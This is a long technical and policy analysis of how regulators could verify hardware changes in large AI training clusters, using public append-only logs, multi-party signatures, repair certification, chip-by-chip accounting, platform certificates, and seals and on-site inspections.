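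A certificate that lets chip B take part in the cluster can expire, but a statement that chip A went to a scrapyard on 3 May should stay on record for as long as anyone may need to look for A. If the certifier later learns that the statement was false, it should add a dated correction and leave the original visible. The scheme should also distinguish a retired chip from one whose key was stolen, because retirement doesn't cast doubt on the chip's earlier reports, whereas a theft could affect any report made after it.

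Revoking a certifier is hard because its signature may be on thousands of approvals. When Google stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust, a web certificate authority, it limited the disruption by continuing to accept those timestamped before a cut-off date. This is sensible when a certifier has been careless but its past work is mostly sound. A cut-off date would not have worked for DigiNotar, another certificate authority, because attackers breached it and issued false certificates that could look genuine. If the sole certifier of a 100,000-chip cluster were breached in the same way, and inspectors needed 15 minutes per chip, examining every chip would take 25,000 hours, or more than a year for 12 people. An independent, dated record of everything the certifier had signed could reduce the work to the approvals made after the breach.

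### Public append-only logs

Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency after the DigiNotar breach to provide such a record for the web. CAs send certificates to public logs that accept additions but no deletions, and each log returns a signed, timestamped receipt. Chrome rejects a public CA's certificate if it lacks these receipts. A false google.com certificate would now either fail in Chrome or appear in a log where Google could find it. Chrome also used log timestamps to decide which Entrust certificates to accept, so Entrust could not have avoided the cut-off by backdating certificates.

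A log of hardware changes could use the same structure, called a Merkle tree. The log computes a hash of each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and then repeats the process until one hash remains. This is the root, which the log signs and publishes. With four records, the calculation is:

- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the log supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes record 3, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the final hash equals the published root, the record is in the log.

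A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level halves the number of hashes. For a million records:

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.93, so the proof needs about 20 hashes

Proving that a record is in a log of one million takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log to two million records adds one more hash. A cluster with nearly 50 repairs a day would take more than 50 years to produce a million records, so proof size would not be an obstacle even for a log that covered dozens of clusters. A similar short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order, which would expose an attempt to delete or rewrite one.

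The log still needs outside observers. Its operator could show one version to the regulator and another to an auditor, each with a valid signature, and the two would find out only by comparing the roots they had received. The log should also run on machines that neither the cluster operator nor the certifier controls. Otherwise, an intruder could compromise both the certifier and its records, as happened at DigiNotar.

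Operators will object to publishing a list of their chips and cables. They could publish a hash of each record combined with a secret random number, and give the record and the number only to the regulator. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely serial numbers and slots until a hash matched. The public could then confirm that nobody had removed a record, but could not check the records for errors. In the public logs of web certificates, Google can spot a google.com certificate that it never requested. No owner watches the log for a dead chip in the same way, so the regulator or the chip maker would have to search for contradictions, such as the same chip identity appearing in two clusters.

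The log's mathematical proofs cannot show that a record is true. Suppose an operator reports that chip A failed and that a contractor shredded it, and the certifier signs after seeing a photograph of a different chip. The record would enter the log on time, and its proof of 20 hashes would still work in ten years, even though chip A might be training a model in another building. The log would help an investigator establish who signed the statement and when, but only after something else had cast doubt on it. Each entry should therefore state whether an inspector saw the chip, the chip answered a challenge, or the certifier accepted the operator's word.

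## Dividing the power to approve a change

Requiring several parties to sign can stop the operator from getting a false approval, whereas a public log can expose one afterwards. Under split credentials, no single party holds everything needed to approve a change. However, honest operators may have to wait for several signers.

### Forms of split credentials

The simplest form is two-person control inside one company, where one engineer enters a change and another approves it from a separate account. This reduces theft and careless mistakes by staff, but it doesn't protect the verifier from the company, because a manager can instruct both engineers and the same IT department can probably reset both accounts.

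With separate signatures, outsiders can take part in approving a change. Each of N parties has its own key, and an approval is valid once at least M of them have signed the same record (M-of-N approval). The signatures show who approved the change, so an investigator knows whom to question if the record turns out to be false. However, every device that checks approvals needs a current list of the signers' public keys.

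A threshold signature uses a single key that no party ever holds in full. Each party has a share of the key, based on a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The line f(x) = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at 7, and each holder receives one point on it: f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 or f(3) = 16. The first and third holders can work out the slope, (16 − 10) / (3 − 1) = 3, and then the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. One holder learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, and requiring three holders takes a parabola instead of a line.

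Reconstructing the key like this would put it on one computer, where somebody could copy it. In a threshold signature, each holder instead computes a partial signature from its share, and software combines M of these into one ordinary signature. A chip then needs only one public key, even if the holders later change. However, the finished signature usually doesn't reveal which holders took part, a serious drawback when a regulator wants to punish whoever approved a false record. Former holders who keep their old shares may still be able to sign together.

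To guard against key theft, each institution can keep its key, or its share of one, in a secure module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. This makes the key difficult to copy but does not prevent its misuse, as the DigiNotar breach showed. For hardware changes, the best combination is probably separate signatures from different institutions, each of which keeps its key in a module it runs itself.

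### From request to valid approval

Suppose an operator wants to link two groups of 500 chips that it had declared separate, and the rule requires three of five signers:

1. The operator writes a request that lists the devices and the new links. It includes a hash of the current baseline inventory, a request number and an expiry date.
2. It sends the request and the evidence to all five signers, and each examines them independently.
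3. Each signer that agrees signs the request.
4. The operator attaches the signatures to the request and loads both into the devices that control the links.
5. Each device checks the signatures against its stored public keys and accepts the request once it has counted three valid signers.

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the last step, written for firmware updates to flexHEG, the proposed sealed unit around an AI chip. The code ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and counts each signer only once. If the operator submitted two signatures from signer 1, one from signer 4 and one from a former signer, the count would be two and the device would refuse the change. If repeat signatures counted, one corrupt signer could approve a change by signing three times.

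A hardware scheme would need to add the inventory hash, number and expiry date. Without them, the operator could save an approval for months, install other chips in the meantime, and then use the approval on a cluster the signers had never examined.

The device that counts the signatures also has to be trustworthy, because a compromised one could accept a request with no signatures. In a companion report, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and that the device could lock if the processors' outputs differ. Either processor could then stop the chip. They also describe a version with three processors, in which two can outvote the third.

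### Five signers, and an operator that controls two

A simple model shows what the extra signatures achieve. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of being corrupt, in which case it will approve any false request, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when a legitimate request arrives. If the signers are independent, the chance that at least M of the five are corrupt is:

P = Σ C(5, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(5 − i), for i from M to 5

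Here C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from five. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance of exactly three corrupt signers is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the cases with four or five brings the total to about 0.12%. A legitimate request fails if at least three signers are unavailable. The same formula, with 10% in place of 5%, puts the chance of that at 0.86%.

| Rule | Wrongful approval | Legitimate request blocked | Wrongful approval if the operator controls two of the five |
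|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 5% | 10% | Not applicable |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% | Certain |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% | 14% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% | 0.73% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 41% | 0.01% |

Requiring approval from three of five signers is much better than relying on a single signer on both measures. Requiring four of five is safer still, but it would block about four repairs a day in a cluster that has nearly 50.

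As the last column shows, this protection can disappear quickly if the operator controls two of the five signers. Under a three-of-five rule, the operator then needs only one corrupt signer among the other three. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, almost three times the risk of relying on one independent signer. Removing the operator's two signers and requiring two of the remaining three would reduce the risk to 0.73%, as would keeping all five signers and requiring four to approve.

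Signers with different owners can still fail together, for example if they all use the same model of secure module or all rely on the same photograph from the operator. If there is a 1% chance that one such problem misleads or compromises all five, the risk under a three-of-five rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding more signers with the same weakness would not help, so it is better for signers to collect evidence in different ways.

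The 5% also describes a lasting condition rather than a separate risk for each request. Three corrupt signers could approve thousands of false records, so a regulator should still audit fully signed changes.

### FlexHEG updates and conflicting signatures

FlexHEG would require approval from M of N parties to update its own rules and firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different updates could need different numbers of signatures. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a setting within an agreed range might take a smaller majority.

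For international agreements, Aarne and Petrie start from a stricter arrangement in which every approver must sign each update. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would put their public keys into each unit during assembly. Each update would expire after a set period, such as three months, and the chip would lock if no valid update had replaced it. A smaller number of approvers could extend the current version, so that a disagreement would not shut down every chip.

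If an extension needs only one signature, a state could use it to cheat. After all the approving states sign a stricter version 8, one of them could secretly sign an extension of version 7 and keep running it in some of its data centres, where the chips cannot detect that version 8 exists.

Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret cooperation harder but gives a small group more power to block one. Chips could also report which version they run, although a state could claim that chips it had moved to a secret site were lost in transit. The third remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a flexHEG processor that adds a serial number or timestamp to everything it signs and keeps a record of what it has signed. The processor could then refuse to extend version 7 into a period that version 8 already covers. Aarne and Petrie leave the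 details to further research. This remedy also requires that no other copy of the key exist. Petrie and Aarne note that proving an update was never signed would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

Conflicting approvals are also a risk for ordinary hardware changes. Suppose a cluster is 100 chips below its limit, and the operator prepares two requests to add 80 chips each. Signers 1, 2 and 3 approve one request, while signers 3, 4 and 5 approve the other. Each request is acceptable alone, but together they exceed the limit, and only signer 3 has seen both.

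Any two groups of M signers, drawn from the same N, share at least this many members:

2M − N

If three of five signers must approve each request, the two groups of approvers may share only one signer, so one corrupt signer may be enough for the trick to work. The chance that at least one of the five is corrupt is 23%. If four of five must approve, at least three signers would have to approve both requests, and the chance that at least three are corrupt is 0.12%. An easier fix is to publish every request in a log before anyone signs it, so that honest signers can refuse a second request that starts from the same inventory.

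### Control over the list of signers

Somebody must be able to replace a signer that closes down or loses its key. That power can defeat the purpose of requiring several signers, because a party that can install new certificates for the other signers can approve changes in their names.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for finding which parties can together cause an action, taking into account exceptional powers such as recovery and updates. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its main case is a signing system from the authors' own company, Havenlon. In the paper's model, the normal route to a signature needs five separately controlled parties, two of which supply approvals. However, one of the other three can replace the certificates that the system uses to check those approvals. After that, a signature still needs three parties, but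 neither approver has to be one of them. The model was built from code and documents, and the result does not show that any product in use has this weakness.

Wu and colleagues also compare two versions of a hypothetical payment system that requires two of three approvers. If all three recover lost credentials through the same service, whoever controls that service can act as any two of them and meet the two-approver requirement alone.

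In the five-signer example, the risk of wrongful approval under a three-of-five rule would rise from 0.12% to at least 5% if one particular signer, acting alone, could replace the others' certificates. If any of the five could do so, the risk would be 23%.

Changing the list of signers should take at least as many signatures as the most sensitive change those signers can approve. Suppose linking two clusters takes four of five signatures, but replacing a signer takes only three. Three corrupt signers could replace the other two with allies and then approve the link. The same applies to flexHEG, where an update can change who approves later updates. But if replacing a signer took all five signatures, one lost key would make the list impossible to change.

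### Vetoes and deadlock

Under an M-of-N rule, the number of refusals needed to block a change is:

N − M + 1

This is three refusals under three of five, two under four of five and one under five of five. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as N − M, but two refusals under three of five leave three signers who can still approve.)

Requiring more signers to approve a change makes the default more likely to stand. A flexHEG update may add a restriction, in which case the default is the existing, looser rules. If every signer must agree, the one most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules can become. When the request is to add chips, the default is a smaller cluster, so under the same requirement the most cautious signer decides whether it can grow. Copying the threshold from one case to the other could therefore have the opposite of the intended effect. It may make sense to let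 two of five signers suspend a suspicious change but require four to approve adding chips.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on vetoes, because other states could otherwise agree on rules that mainly restrict one rival's chips. Suppose two rival blocs each appoint two signers and a neutral body appoints the fifth. If a change needs three signatures, either bloc can outvote the other when the neutral signer agrees. If it needs four, at least one must come from each bloc, so either bloc can block the change. Requiring four protects better against unfair decisions, but it also lets one bloc stop its rival's repairs.

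The effects of a deadlock depend on what happens without an approval. If chips lock when an update expires, an approver can demand concessions by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips could even disable everyone else's. They suggest letting locked chips run small workloads, although they expect this fallback to be very hard to build at first. A deadlock over hardware changes would be less sudden, since the cluster could keep running with its existing parts, though it would shrink as they failed.

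Aarne and Petrie suggest that an operating licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. No single state would have a veto, and disabling the chip would require all of them to refuse. This would protect operators from one hostile government, but it would also weaken licensing as a response to missing chips, because a state that had hidden some of its own chips could continue to license them.

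### Unresponsive signers and emergency repairs

Ansari discusses related proposals in which several parties would have to sign before a large training run could begin. No prototype exists, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Open questions include how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how to choose signatories, and how much delay approval would add. Delay would matter even more for hardware changes, which are far more frequent than large training runs.

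Treating silence as consent after a deadline would raise the risk of wrongful approval. In the five-signer example, a false request would then succeed if at least three signers were corrupt or unavailable. Each signer has a 14.5% chance of being one or the other, so the risk rises from 0.12% to 2.4%. An attacker could increase it further by forcing honest signers offline.

Appointing deputies works better. Suppose each of the five institutions has two people who can sign for it, with the same independent risks as before. At each institution, the chance that both are unavailable is 1%, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 9.75%. A four-of-five rule would then have a 0.04% risk of wrongful approval and block only 0.1% of legitimate requests. Both figures are lower than under a three-of-five rule without deputies. The benefit would be smaller in practice, since two people at one institution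 may share a manager or lose their internet connection at the same time.

Some work should not wait for approval. An operator must be free to disconnect a burning rack, because disconnecting it adds no computing power, and the signers can review the replacement afterwards. For routine failures, the signers can approve a pool of identical spares in advance, provided that each spare replaces a chip that leaves service.

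For emergencies, a scheme could also let two of five signers issue a temporary approval that expires after a few days unless a third signs. As the table shows, this has a 2.3% risk of wrongful approval, and an operator that controlled two signers could approve any change. Temporary approval should therefore apply only to changes that an inspector can reverse, and the scheme should limit how often each operator can use it. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the normal rule by describing every change as an emergency.

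### Choosing the signatories

A regulator choosing signatories should count the parties that can control their signatures, not the signatories themselves. Two inspection companies with the same owner provide only one independent check. Five institutions in one country may also provide only one if its government can order all of them to sign. The regulator should also ask who pays each signatory, who can reset its credentials and who administers its secure module.

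Adding signatories can make a scheme more acceptable, but it can also slow the scheme down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller states could share one approver's position, which would give them a say without giving each a veto. They also mention that large multinational companies might negotiate votes for themselves. For hardware changes, this would be risky if the companies operated clusters, because they could approve one another's false requests. Even without an explicit agreement, each company would have a reason to be lenient towards others that might later review its cluster.

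## Certifying the replacement of a failed part

Most of the requests a cluster's signers receive will probably be for repairs. Repairs also give an operator a plausible reason to take a working chip out of the building or bring a new one in.

### One accelerator, from fault report to disposal

Suppose accelerator A in slot 4 of server 17 fails, and the operator wants to replace it with B, an identical spare. No published scheme for AI governance appears to set out the whole procedure, but it could work as follows:

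| Step | Who acts | Evidence to keep | What a false entry would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault report | The operator's monitoring software and an engineer | Error logs and test results, signed before anyone opens the server | A works, but the operator reports that it failed |
| Removal | A technician and a witness | A's last signed reply if it can give one, its serial number, photographs and the time | The technician removes a different chip, or removes nothing |
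| Identification of B | The technician and the verifier | B's certificate and its reply to a fresh challenge | B is faster than A, or answers from another server |
| Approval | The certifier | A signed approval that names A, B, the slot and the current inventory | The operator reuses an old approval for a second new chip |
| Inventory update | The operator, with a copy to an outside log | A new entry that refers to the previous one | The entry lists B but omits other chips that arrived with it |
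| Custody or destruction | A custodian independent of the operator | A signed receipt, then a record of return or destruction | The custodian receives a different dead chip in A's place |

Software usually detects the fault. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that collects data from every GPU every 5–20 seconds. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. It stores its data only temporarily, in the servers' memory, so an operator would have to save and sign it before a restart erased it.

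Some faults are hard for anyone to confirm, such as silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Meta traced 37 interruptions from this and similar numerical problems to seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that intensive training can expose defects that factory tests would probably miss. If an inspector tests A and finds nothing wrong, the operator may still have told the truth. Meta's engineers look for such faults by repeating the same calculation and comparing the results. An inspector could do this with A, although an occasional fault might not recur during the test.

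The verifier should challenge A again before the technician unplugs it. A chip with faulty memory may still be able to sign a reply, and the reply would confirm which chip is being removed. If A cannot answer, the record depends on its serial number, the photographs and the witness. B should answer its challenge after installation, and the server's signed list of parts should then include B.

Custody of the old chip matters more than the fault report. An operator that falsely reports a failure gains little if it has to give up A, because it loses a working chip. To benefit, it would have to keep A and hand over another chip, perhaps a broken one of the same model bought second-hand. The custodian should therefore focus on confirming that the chip is A rather than on whether it works.

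### How many repairs to expect

Estimates of the workload often start from Meta's Llama 3 run, which used 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 58.7% of the run's 419 unexpected interruptions to GPU problems of all kinds. A commonly quoted count for the narrower category of faulty GPUs is 148. However, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives that category's share as 30.1%, which would be only about 126 interruptions. Scaling the higher count to 100,000 GPUs gives:

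148 / 54 days × 100,000 / 16,384 ≈ 17 faults a day, or about 6,100 a year

In newer data from Meta, Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight in each server would have about 29 interruptions a day, compared with nearly 50 at the Llama 3 rate. GPU computing faults, formerly the leading cause, had fallen to 7.4% of the total, partly because Meta isolates faulty chips aggressively. Memory faults had become the leading cause, at 22.9%. Faults in the GPU's memory, computing and cooling account for 214 of the 678 interruptions, or about 9 a day in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. That count excludes some GPU faults that Meta recorded under PCIe devices.

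But Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. That is nearly three times the rate scaled up from their smaller job, so a regulator should not assume that failures rise in proportion to the number of chips. Small runs are an even less reliable guide. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites one or two GPU failures a week for BLOOM, an earlier language model trained on 384 GPUs, which would scale to 37 to 74 a day on 100,000 GPUs.

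| Basis for the estimate at 100,000 GPUs | GPU faults a day | GPU faults a year | Working chips lost from the count if 5% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 148 faulty GPUs | 17 | 6,100 | 305 |
| Llama 3, 30.1% of interruptions | 14 | 5,200 | 260 |
| Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs | 9 | 3,300 | 165 |
| A failure every 18 minutes, with the same mix of causes as on 32,000 GPUs | 25 | 9,200 | 460 |

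The last column assumes that every fault leads to a replacement, which overstates the number of replacements. A reset may clear a fault, and one bad part can interrupt training several times before anyone identifies it. But the data cover only faults that interrupted a training job, not those in idle machines or in chips that serve customers.

A loss of 305 chips would be only 0.3% of the cluster. But the chips would be worth about $9 million at $30,000 each, and they would amount to about 19 times the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s.

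Statistics alone would probably not expose the false reports, because the true failure rate is too uncertain. The estimates in the table run from 3,300 to 9,200 failures a year, and an operator could attribute an extra 305 to a bad batch of memory. If the verifier knew the true rate, the extra 305 would stand out, because a yearly total of 6,100 independent failures would typically vary by only about √6,100, or 78.

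The review looks manageable. At 15 minutes each, 17 replacements a day would take just over four hours to review, and 25 would take just over six. The earlier estimate of 12 hours assumed that every interruption needed a new part. In Meta's newer data, about a quarter of interruptions came from software bugs, host maintenance, kernel faults and system reboots, most of which would not require a new part.

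### Accounting for removed chips

A verifier doesn't need to know the true failure rate if it can account for every chip. Over any period, the following should balance:

chips at the start + deliveries = installed + spares + in custody + returned to the maker + destroyed

Suppose a cluster starts the month with 100,000 installed chips and 600 spares, and receives 400 more spares. The operator must then account for 101,000 chips. During the month, the operator replaces 510 chips, which leaves 100,000 installed and 490 spares. Receipts show that 300 of the removed chips went back to the maker, 150 were destroyed and 59 are in custody. That makes 100,999, so one chip is missing.

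The records have to account for each individual chip as well as the total number. Otherwise, the operator could substitute any dead chip of the same model for a missing one. If chip A is missing, the case should be closed only when the operator produces A or convincing evidence of what happened to it.

Each receipt should come from whoever took the chip. The maker can sign for a chip returned under warranty, which gives the verifier evidence from a company with its own records of the chip's identity. If the maker repairs A and sells it again, A should appear as a delivery in its next owner's inventory, so a scheme should mark an identity as permanently retired only once the chip is destroyed. The custodian should check the identity before destruction, since fragments may no longer reveal it.

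Storing removed chips until an inspector can examine them would take little space. At 17 removals a day, a month's worth is about 510 chips, which could fit in a locked room. Someone other than the operator should have a key to that room.

The deadline for handing chips over matters more than the size of the room. An operator with a two-day deadline may hold 34 removed chips at any time, while one with a 30-day deadline may hold 510 and could use the working ones elsewhere in the meantime. The inventory should list A as "removed, not yet received" until the custodian signs, so that a late delivery is visible.

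### Repairs that cannot wait

Meta estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. If all the GPUs have to restart together, recovery takes up to 10 of those minutes, so waiting another eight for a person to approve each replacement could leave no time for training. Salpekar and colleagues cut the stall to about three minutes by letting unaffected groups of GPUs continue, and they recommend keeping a few GPUs on standby.

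Smaller operators use spares too. The team training K2, an open language model, kept four spare servers alongside the 60 in use. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), when a server failed, the team immediately replaced it with a spare and resumed training from the last saved copy of the model.

With spares, the failed server leaves the training run within minutes, but technicians can open it later. The certifier can review the physical repair in between. If each failed GPU idles a server of eight, 17 failures a day idle 136 chips for every day of delay, or 0.14% of the cluster. A week's delay would idle almost 1%. A scheme can reduce this cost in four ways, each of which gives something away:

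| Method | How it saves time | What the verifier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approve spares in advance | The operator can use B immediately | The operator legitimately holds extra working chips |
| Issue provisional certificates that expire | B can work while the certifier examines the evidence | With a seven-day limit, about 119 unreviewed chips may be in use at once |
| Review repairs in daily batches | The certifier handles about 17 requests together | Either repairs wait up to a day or chips run unreviewed for that long, and reviewers may look less closely at each case |
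| Approve low-risk parts after the fact | The operator never waits | The certifier can discover a bad change but not prevent it |

An operator could expand a cluster by connecting its approved spares. At K2's ratio, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 6,700 spares, enough to expand it by nearly 7%. The simplest safeguard is to count spares towards the cluster's limit. A large operator could also manage with proportionally fewer spares. With weekly deliveries and 17 replacements a day, it would need about 120 to cover average use, and some extra for weeks with more failures.

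A provisional certificate works only if B loses access when the certificate expires, for example because the other chips stop exchanging data with B or B's licence runs out. The scheme should also allow only one provisional certificate per chip. Otherwise, an operator could keep renewing the certificate and never submit the evidence. Like other temporary approvals, provisional certificates suit identical replacements better than additions.

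Besides being faster, daily batches let a certifier see all the day's requests together. The certifier may then notice that 12 of the 17 failed chips came from one rack, or that the same technician reported them.

Approval after the fact suits fans, power supplies and most storage drives. A sudden increase in reported failures of these parts does not prove cheating. Salpekar and colleagues report that faults in PCIe devices, negligible in Meta's previous version, rose to 18% of interruptions, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives. A scheme should require questions about such a jump before any penalties.

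It would be sensible to approve a limited pool of identical accelerators in advance and review their use daily. Provisional certificates could cover the rare cases when the pool runs out.

### Platform certificates and their updates

The computer industry already has a standard format for recording a machine's parts and later changes to them. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) defines a platform certificate as a signed statement that a particular machine contains a particular security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The certificate must identify the TPM, the machine's manufacturer, model and version, and the issuer. It may also include the machine's serial number and a list of its parts with their serial numbers. A cluster scheme would have to require these optional fields.

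When someone changes the machine, they can issue a "delta" certificate instead of replacing the original. The delta refers to the previous certificate and lists only the parts added, modified or deleted. For server 17, the first delta would list A as deleted and B as added. If B failed a year later, a second delta would refer to the first and list B as deleted and C as added. Anyone reading the certificates in order can reconstruct what the server should contain.

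The specification lets any authorised entity that modifies a machine, typically a system integrator or a reseller, issue a delta certificate. An authorised company can therefore self-certify its changes in a standard format. The issuer must verify that the delta certificate adequately describes the changes and refers to the right earlier certificate.

The Trusted Computing Group states in the current version, published in January 2026, that any entity can issue a platform certificate, so an owner may issue its own too. Whoever relies on the certificate can set a policy on which issuers to trust. For example, a regulator could accept the operator's signature on a delta for a new fan but require an outside certifier's signature when B replaces A.

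The format has some awkward features for cluster repairs. Under the 2020 text:

- A delta must expire on the same date as the original certificate, so it cannot serve as a provisional approval that lasts a week.
- Nobody may use a delta to cover replacement of the TPM. If a failed motherboard takes the TPM with it, the server needs a new platform certificate, and the inventory must link the old identity to the new one.
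- Deleting A from the list shows that it has left server 17, not where it went.

Two deltas could also refer to the same earlier certificate but describe different repairs, and an outside log would help to expose the conflict. The certificates also do not solve the completeness problem, because each describes only one machine.

### Checking a server against its certificate

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried out this kind of certificate on laptops and servers. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022) describes a prototype built with manufacturers including Dell, Intel and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The prototype covers checks on delivery and during use. Customers may also create their own baseline records, which supports the view that an owner can issue certificates.

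Dell's tool for servers first checks that the stored certificate leads back to Dell's root certificate. It then challenges a controller inside the server to prove that it holds the matching private key. The tool compares the parts in the server with those on the certificate only if both checks succeed. If someone has swapped or removed a listed part, the tool reports a mismatch and logs the expected and detected parts. The operator would then have to account for the difference with a certificate or repair record.

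Other equipment in the project produced evidence that would be useful for certifying repairs. Seagate's hard drives could answer challenges with their own keys, so a tool could authenticate the drive itself instead of reading its serial number. Some HP computers had a sensor that recorded each time someone removed the cover. A similar sensor on an AI server would let a verifier compare the number of openings with the number of reported repairs.

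Like the operator-run certificate systems, the prototype gives a verifier little protection from the operator, because the operator would run the checking software. The listed parts that Intel's tool scanned include processors, memory, power supplies and drives, but not accelerators. NIST warned in 2022 that the project included proof-of-concept tools that were not yet commercial products.

In a fictional case in the NIST guide, a company rushes replacement servers into service on nights and weekends, with help from the reseller's technicians, and later discovers that the servers contain counterfeit parts and malware. An emergency procedure should therefore postpone the paperwork if necessary, but not the check on B's identity.

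### Minor changes to certified voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which certifies voting systems, offers a precedent for outside review of small hardware changes. According to its *Engineering Change Orders*, a voting system test laboratory must review and endorse even a minor change to a certified system's hardware, and the EAC must then approve it. If they do not accept that the change is minor, the manufacturer must submit it for testing as a modification.

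The manufacturer therefore cannot avoid scrutiny just by calling a change minor, as Boeing in effect did with MCAS. The commission also publishes a register of approved changes, so if a change later causes trouble, the public can see which laboratory endorsed it. For example, one entry shows that the laboratory Pro V&V handled a change to Dominion's Democracy Suite 5.5-B, which the commission approved on 31 March 2022.

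The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *NOC 09-03* gives a useful test for minor changes to a system's technical documentation. A change is not minor if it could affect reliability, functionality, capability or operability. Under a similar test for clusters, replacing an A100 with an identical chip could be minor, but replacing it with an H100 could not.

The register lists versions of voting systems, not individual machines in polling stations. The closest equivalent for a cluster would be approving a new type of spare, such as a revised version of the same accelerator. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Changes to Certified Systems* allows one change order to cover several systems if the applicant declares them at the start. A revised accelerator would likewise need only one central review, as a new tachograph design does.

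An earlier version of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's rules defined the route for minor changes to hardware. The commission's *NOC 19-01* extended it to software, citing fast-moving cybersecurity threats and manufacturers' need to respond quickly. Cluster operators could make the same argument for firmware patches. A regulator could accept that argument for a storage drive's firmware, but a small error in firmware that measures an accelerator or reports its identity could invalidate every later check on that chip.

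## Checking the machines in person

An inspector in the data hall can check the hardware without trusting a chip's firmware or the operator's paperwork. They can open server 17 to see whether chip B is in slot 4, follow a cable to its far end, or look behind a door marked "storage". Certificates cover only the equipment that somebody chose to certify, so inspections are most useful for finding what the certificates omit, such as an unlisted chip, a cable between two groups declared separate, or a broken seal.

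Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras, while most other ways of verifying an AI agreement need years of research. They think access to the site can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

### Labels and cables

Reading serial numbers is the simplest check, but an operator that has sold a chip can put that chip's label on a dead card of the same model. The inspector should therefore compare the label with the chip's signed reply to a challenge. Since a chip in another building could send that reply over the network, the inspector should first disconnect the server and then challenge the chip through their own equipment. A correct reply must then come from inside the server, unless the server contains a hidden radio. For A100s, which don't support Nvidia's signed reports, the inspector has only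 the label, the chip's appearance and the maker's sales records.

Wiring takes longer to check, because optical cables look alike and often run under floors. An inspector can send a test signal into one end of a cable and find where it comes out, without relying on the operator's network software. But the result holds only for that moment, because a technician can move the cable after the inspector leaves. The operator can also regroup some GPUs in software alone.

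### Seals and cameras

After verifying a server, the inspector puts a numbered seal across its cover and photographs the seal. If the seal is intact on the next visit, the inspector can usually leave the server closed. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the server, but not what they did inside.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, relies heavily on seals and cameras. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the agency's figures of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras worldwide. Sealing every eight-chip server in a cluster of 100,000 chips would take 12,500 seals, more than half the IAEA's total. Sealing racks of 72 chips would take only about 1,400, but each repair would break a seal that also protects 71 other chips. At 17 repairs a day, inspectors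 would have to recheck up to 1,200 chips daily.

Cameras can reduce that work by recording what the technician does while the seal is off. Cameras at doors can also record equipment arriving and leaving between visits. But if a camera fails for a night, inspectors may have to recount everything within its view.

Inspectors can also check what leaves the site without going inside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile as they left certain former missile factories. This would work less well for chips, because an accelerator fits in a backpack. It could still catch an operator removing thousands of chips, since 2,400 of them would fill 300 servers.

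### Sealed enclosures

The sealed enclosure in the flexHEG proposal could be tamper-evident, meaning that it leaves traces of interference for an inspector to find. It could instead be tamper-responsive, meaning that it detects an attack and permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass its rules or extract its keys.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past use, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Tamper evidence is not enough to back a promise about future use, because an operator that no longer fears discovery could break open every enclosure and keep training. Ansari, by analogy with the IAEA, favours tamper evidence as the general standard over trying to make the hardware tamper-proof.

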